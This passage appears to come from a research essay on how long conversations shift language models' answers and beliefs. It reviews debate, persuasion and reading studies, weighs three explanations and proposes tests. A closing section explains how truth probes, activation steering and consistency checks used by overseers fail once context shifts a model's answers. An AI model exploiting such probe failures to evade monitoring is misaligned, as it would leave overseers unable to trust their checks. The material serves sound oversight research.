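Large shifts also occur when nobody asks a model to play a character. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models to choose between two positions, gave them a task, and then asked again. In some tasks, two models debated a moral dilemma or a request that might be unsafe, or one tried to persuade the other. In others, a model read a long political text or researched a political figure. The table shows how often the models changed their choice.

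| Model | Debate | Persuasion | Reading | Research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7% | 72.7% | 13.5% | 1.7% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 24.9% | 27.2% | 18.4% | 10.6% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4% | 37.8% | 12.2% | 10.1% |
| Grok 4 | not tested | not tested | 27.2% | 10.8% |

A model may change its answer after a moral debate because the other side made a good argument, so the change isn't necessarily a fault. The effect of reading is more revealing, because it consistently moved the models toward the politics of the text. Random variation can't explain much of GPT-5's shift, because its answers to the same political questions changed only 1.7% of the time after research. The models' actions changed too, though not always by the same amount. For example, a model might state the same view as before but choose a different tool for a task.

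Geng and colleagues also tested whether the relevant facts in a text caused the shift, by hiding the sentences most closely related to each survey question. With three conservative texts and a smaller set of questions, Grok 4's answers shifted 90% of the time, both with the full text and with the 200 most relevant sentences hidden. Geng and colleagues conclude that the overall framing matters more than the relevant facts. But the answers also shifted 90% of the time when Grok 4 saw only those 200 sentences, so either part of the text was enough to cause the shift. Almost any part of a political book reveals its author's politics, so this is what one would expect if the model was inferring a point of view.

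### Consistent mistakes

If a system answers two related questions correctly, the answers will agree whether or not they come from the same internal model. Mistakes are more informative, since separate processes are unlikely to make matching errors by chance. Wolfram and Schein (2025), in *World Models and Consistent Mistakes in LLMs*, used this idea to test GPT-4o. GPT-4o made the same mistakes when a prompt was rephrased or translated, but its results were often inconsistent across substantially different prompts that relied on the same information. They conclude that GPT-4o's responses may not reflect a single universal world model.

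Suppose a model always overstates the population of one town, in English and in French. If it uses the same stored number to compare towns, it should make a matching error when asked whether that town is larger than its neighbor. If it learned to make comparisons separately, it may get this one right. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) showed that a model can do well on tasks while the world model implied by its outputs is incoherent, so good performance also doesn't settle whether a model has a single world model.

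Some mistakes also persist in a new conversation. In *Not One Belief*, Tran (2026) studied 81 trivia answers that Qwen2.5-7B got wrong twice in a row. Asking again, up to a fifth turn, corrected two of them, and starting a new conversation corrected none. When the user supplied the right answer, the model corrected 75% to 95% of them, depending on the wording. But a plausible wrong answer from the user could also change the model's correct answers to wrong ones, so recognizing the right answer can't fully explain the corrections.

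### Three explanations

One explanation is that the model acts as a mixture over sources, and the context changes their weights. *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026) describes a related proposal, that models group truthful and untruthful characters found in their training text and infer which one they are dealing with. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) provides some quantitative support. It found that Llama-3.1-8B's behavior followed an S-shaped curve in N^(1−α), where N is the number of examples in its context. Pushing the activations in a chosen direction shifted the curve, as if it had changed the model's initial belief. An exact mixture of two sources, given independent and equally informative examples, would follow such a curve with α = 0.

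Another explanation is that the model learned several rules separately, and the context determines which rule applies. The third is that the model has one stable account of the facts but varies how it answers, so it may say things that it represents as false.

| Finding | Reweighted mixture of sources | Patchwork of rules | Stable model, variable manner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers on the topic flip but general facts don't | Expected, if the sources disagree only about the topic | Possible | Expected, if the role affects only that topic |
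| The "factuality" score flips too | Expected, if it reflects the favored source's view | Possible | Unexpected, unless the score measures something else |
| Scripts by other models work, but stories have little effect | Expected, because a story says little about the assistant's own views | Possible | Expected |
| Character prompts barely change truth scores | Possible, if the scores reflect facts and not the source | Possible | Expected |
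| Reading shifts answers even without the relevant sentences | Expected | Possible | Expected, if the model adopts the author's tone |
| The same mistakes recur across phrasings and languages | Expected only if the favored sources share the mistakes | Expected, if the same rule applies | Expected |
| Different prompts that use the same information disagree | Possible, if they favor different sources | Expected | Unexpected, unless the model reasons badly from what it knows |

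Most of these findings don't distinguish between the explanations. The patchwork explanation is compatible with every row, but most rows give it little support because it would have allowed the opposite result too. Its best support comes from Wolfram and Schein, who found that GPT-4o was more consistent across languages than across tasks. A simple mixture over writers doesn't explain this, because changing a prompt's language should change its likely authors at least as much as changing the task does.

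A predictor can also be a mixture over sources and have a stable model of the facts. In the wet-hair example, the predictor gave the claim about colds a 10% chance of being true in both contexts, and only its forecast of the answer changed. The two explanations differ in whether the model's probability for the fact itself changes when the context contains no evidence about it. The character experiments suggest that it often stays the same, while the Gemma conversations suggest that it may not, if the direction measures factuality.

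### Experiments that could separate them

The averaging test could help distinguish a mixture from a patchwork. A mixture's answers after different conversations, weighted by how often each kind of conversation occurs, should average to the answer it gives with no prior conversation. There is no particular reason to expect this of a patchwork, except where training has pushed it to meet the condition. Passing the test wouldn't rule out a stable model with a variable manner, because its answers could average out too.

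Chatbots complicate the test because developers have trained them to answer as a helpful assistant even when a question comes with no other text. That training acts as a context itself, so the answer may not be an average at all. A model that has only been pretrained would be a better subject. The test would also need a representative sample of conversations, but researchers have mostly chosen dramatic ones.

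A sharper test would compare how context changes a model's answers to several questions. If only two sources matter, each answer should change in proportion to how much the sources disagree about it. Suppose one source gives "yes" probabilities of 5% and 10% on two questions, and the other gives 80% and 60%. A conversation that raises the second source's weight by 0.4 should raise the answers by 30 and 20 points, and one that raises it by 0.2 should raise them by 15 and 10. The ratio should stay at three to two, but nothing would keep it there if the model had learned a separate rule for each question. The pattern is less simple with more sources, but a few sources still couldn't produce arbitrary changes across hundreds of questions.

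Researchers could test for a stable model of the facts by applying the probe from von Klinski and colleagues to the conversations that Lampinen and colleagues replayed, using the same Gemma model. If the probe's scores still matched the facts while the answers flipped, the model would have kept a usable record of the truth. If the scores flipped too, that would further weaken the stable-model explanation, although the probe might be measuring something else. Researchers could also check, as Sturgeon and colleagues did, whether the model uses its new claims in later reasoning or abandons them when challenged.

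Studies of this kind also need conversations that contain evidence, because a useful model must sometimes change its answers. *BeliefShift* (2026), a benchmark for changes of belief over time, includes a test of whether models can distinguish new evidence from conversational pressure.

### Probes and checks that assume a fixed meaning of "true"

A truth probe is useful to an overseer only if a high score means the same thing in the conversation being inspected as it did in the probe's training data. In the chakras conversation, a monitor using the "factuality" direction would have approved false answers and flagged true ones. It would still have looked reliable in a test on general facts at that point in the conversation, because the scores on general facts hadn't flipped.

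Probes found by searching for consistency can also fail when the context changes. Lampinen and colleagues ran contrast-consistent search 100 times and kept the 70 runs that classified general facts with at least 90% accuracy without any earlier conversation. After a long conversation, many of these probes did worse than chance, sometimes even on general facts. Tran found that a fixed probe can also mislead when a model repeats its answers. For 79 of 80 questions, a probe fitted on Qwen2.5-7B to detect correct first answers gave wrong answers higher scores after the model repeated them. The probe seemed to track whether an answer persisted, though this result did not hold up on most of the other models.

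Changing the activations directly is risky for the same reason. Lampinen and colleagues fitted a direction in Gemma's activations. With no earlier conversation, pushing the activations in that direction made Gemma more likely to answer yes to questions about chakras. After the chakras conversation, the same push made it more likely to answer no. The intervention had similar effects before and after the consciousness conversation, so an intervention that works in one long conversation may fail in another.

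Better training data can remove a probe's known faults, but there may be others. On Gemma 4 31B, the new probe, based on "Did you lie?", was nearly perfect on all three tests that von Klinski and colleagues designed to expose false cues. But it scored only 0.171 when true and false answers followed the same character description. Fitting and testing probes on long conversations would give a better idea of when to trust them.

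Consistency checks have a similar weakness if all the questions come at the end of one conversation, because that conversation may have shifted every answer toward the same mistaken point of view. An overseer can check for this by asking the same questions in a new conversation, where Gemma would have answered many of the questions about chakras differently. But this reveals only the errors that the old conversation caused, and in Tran's experiment a new conversation corrected none of the 81 persistent mistakes.
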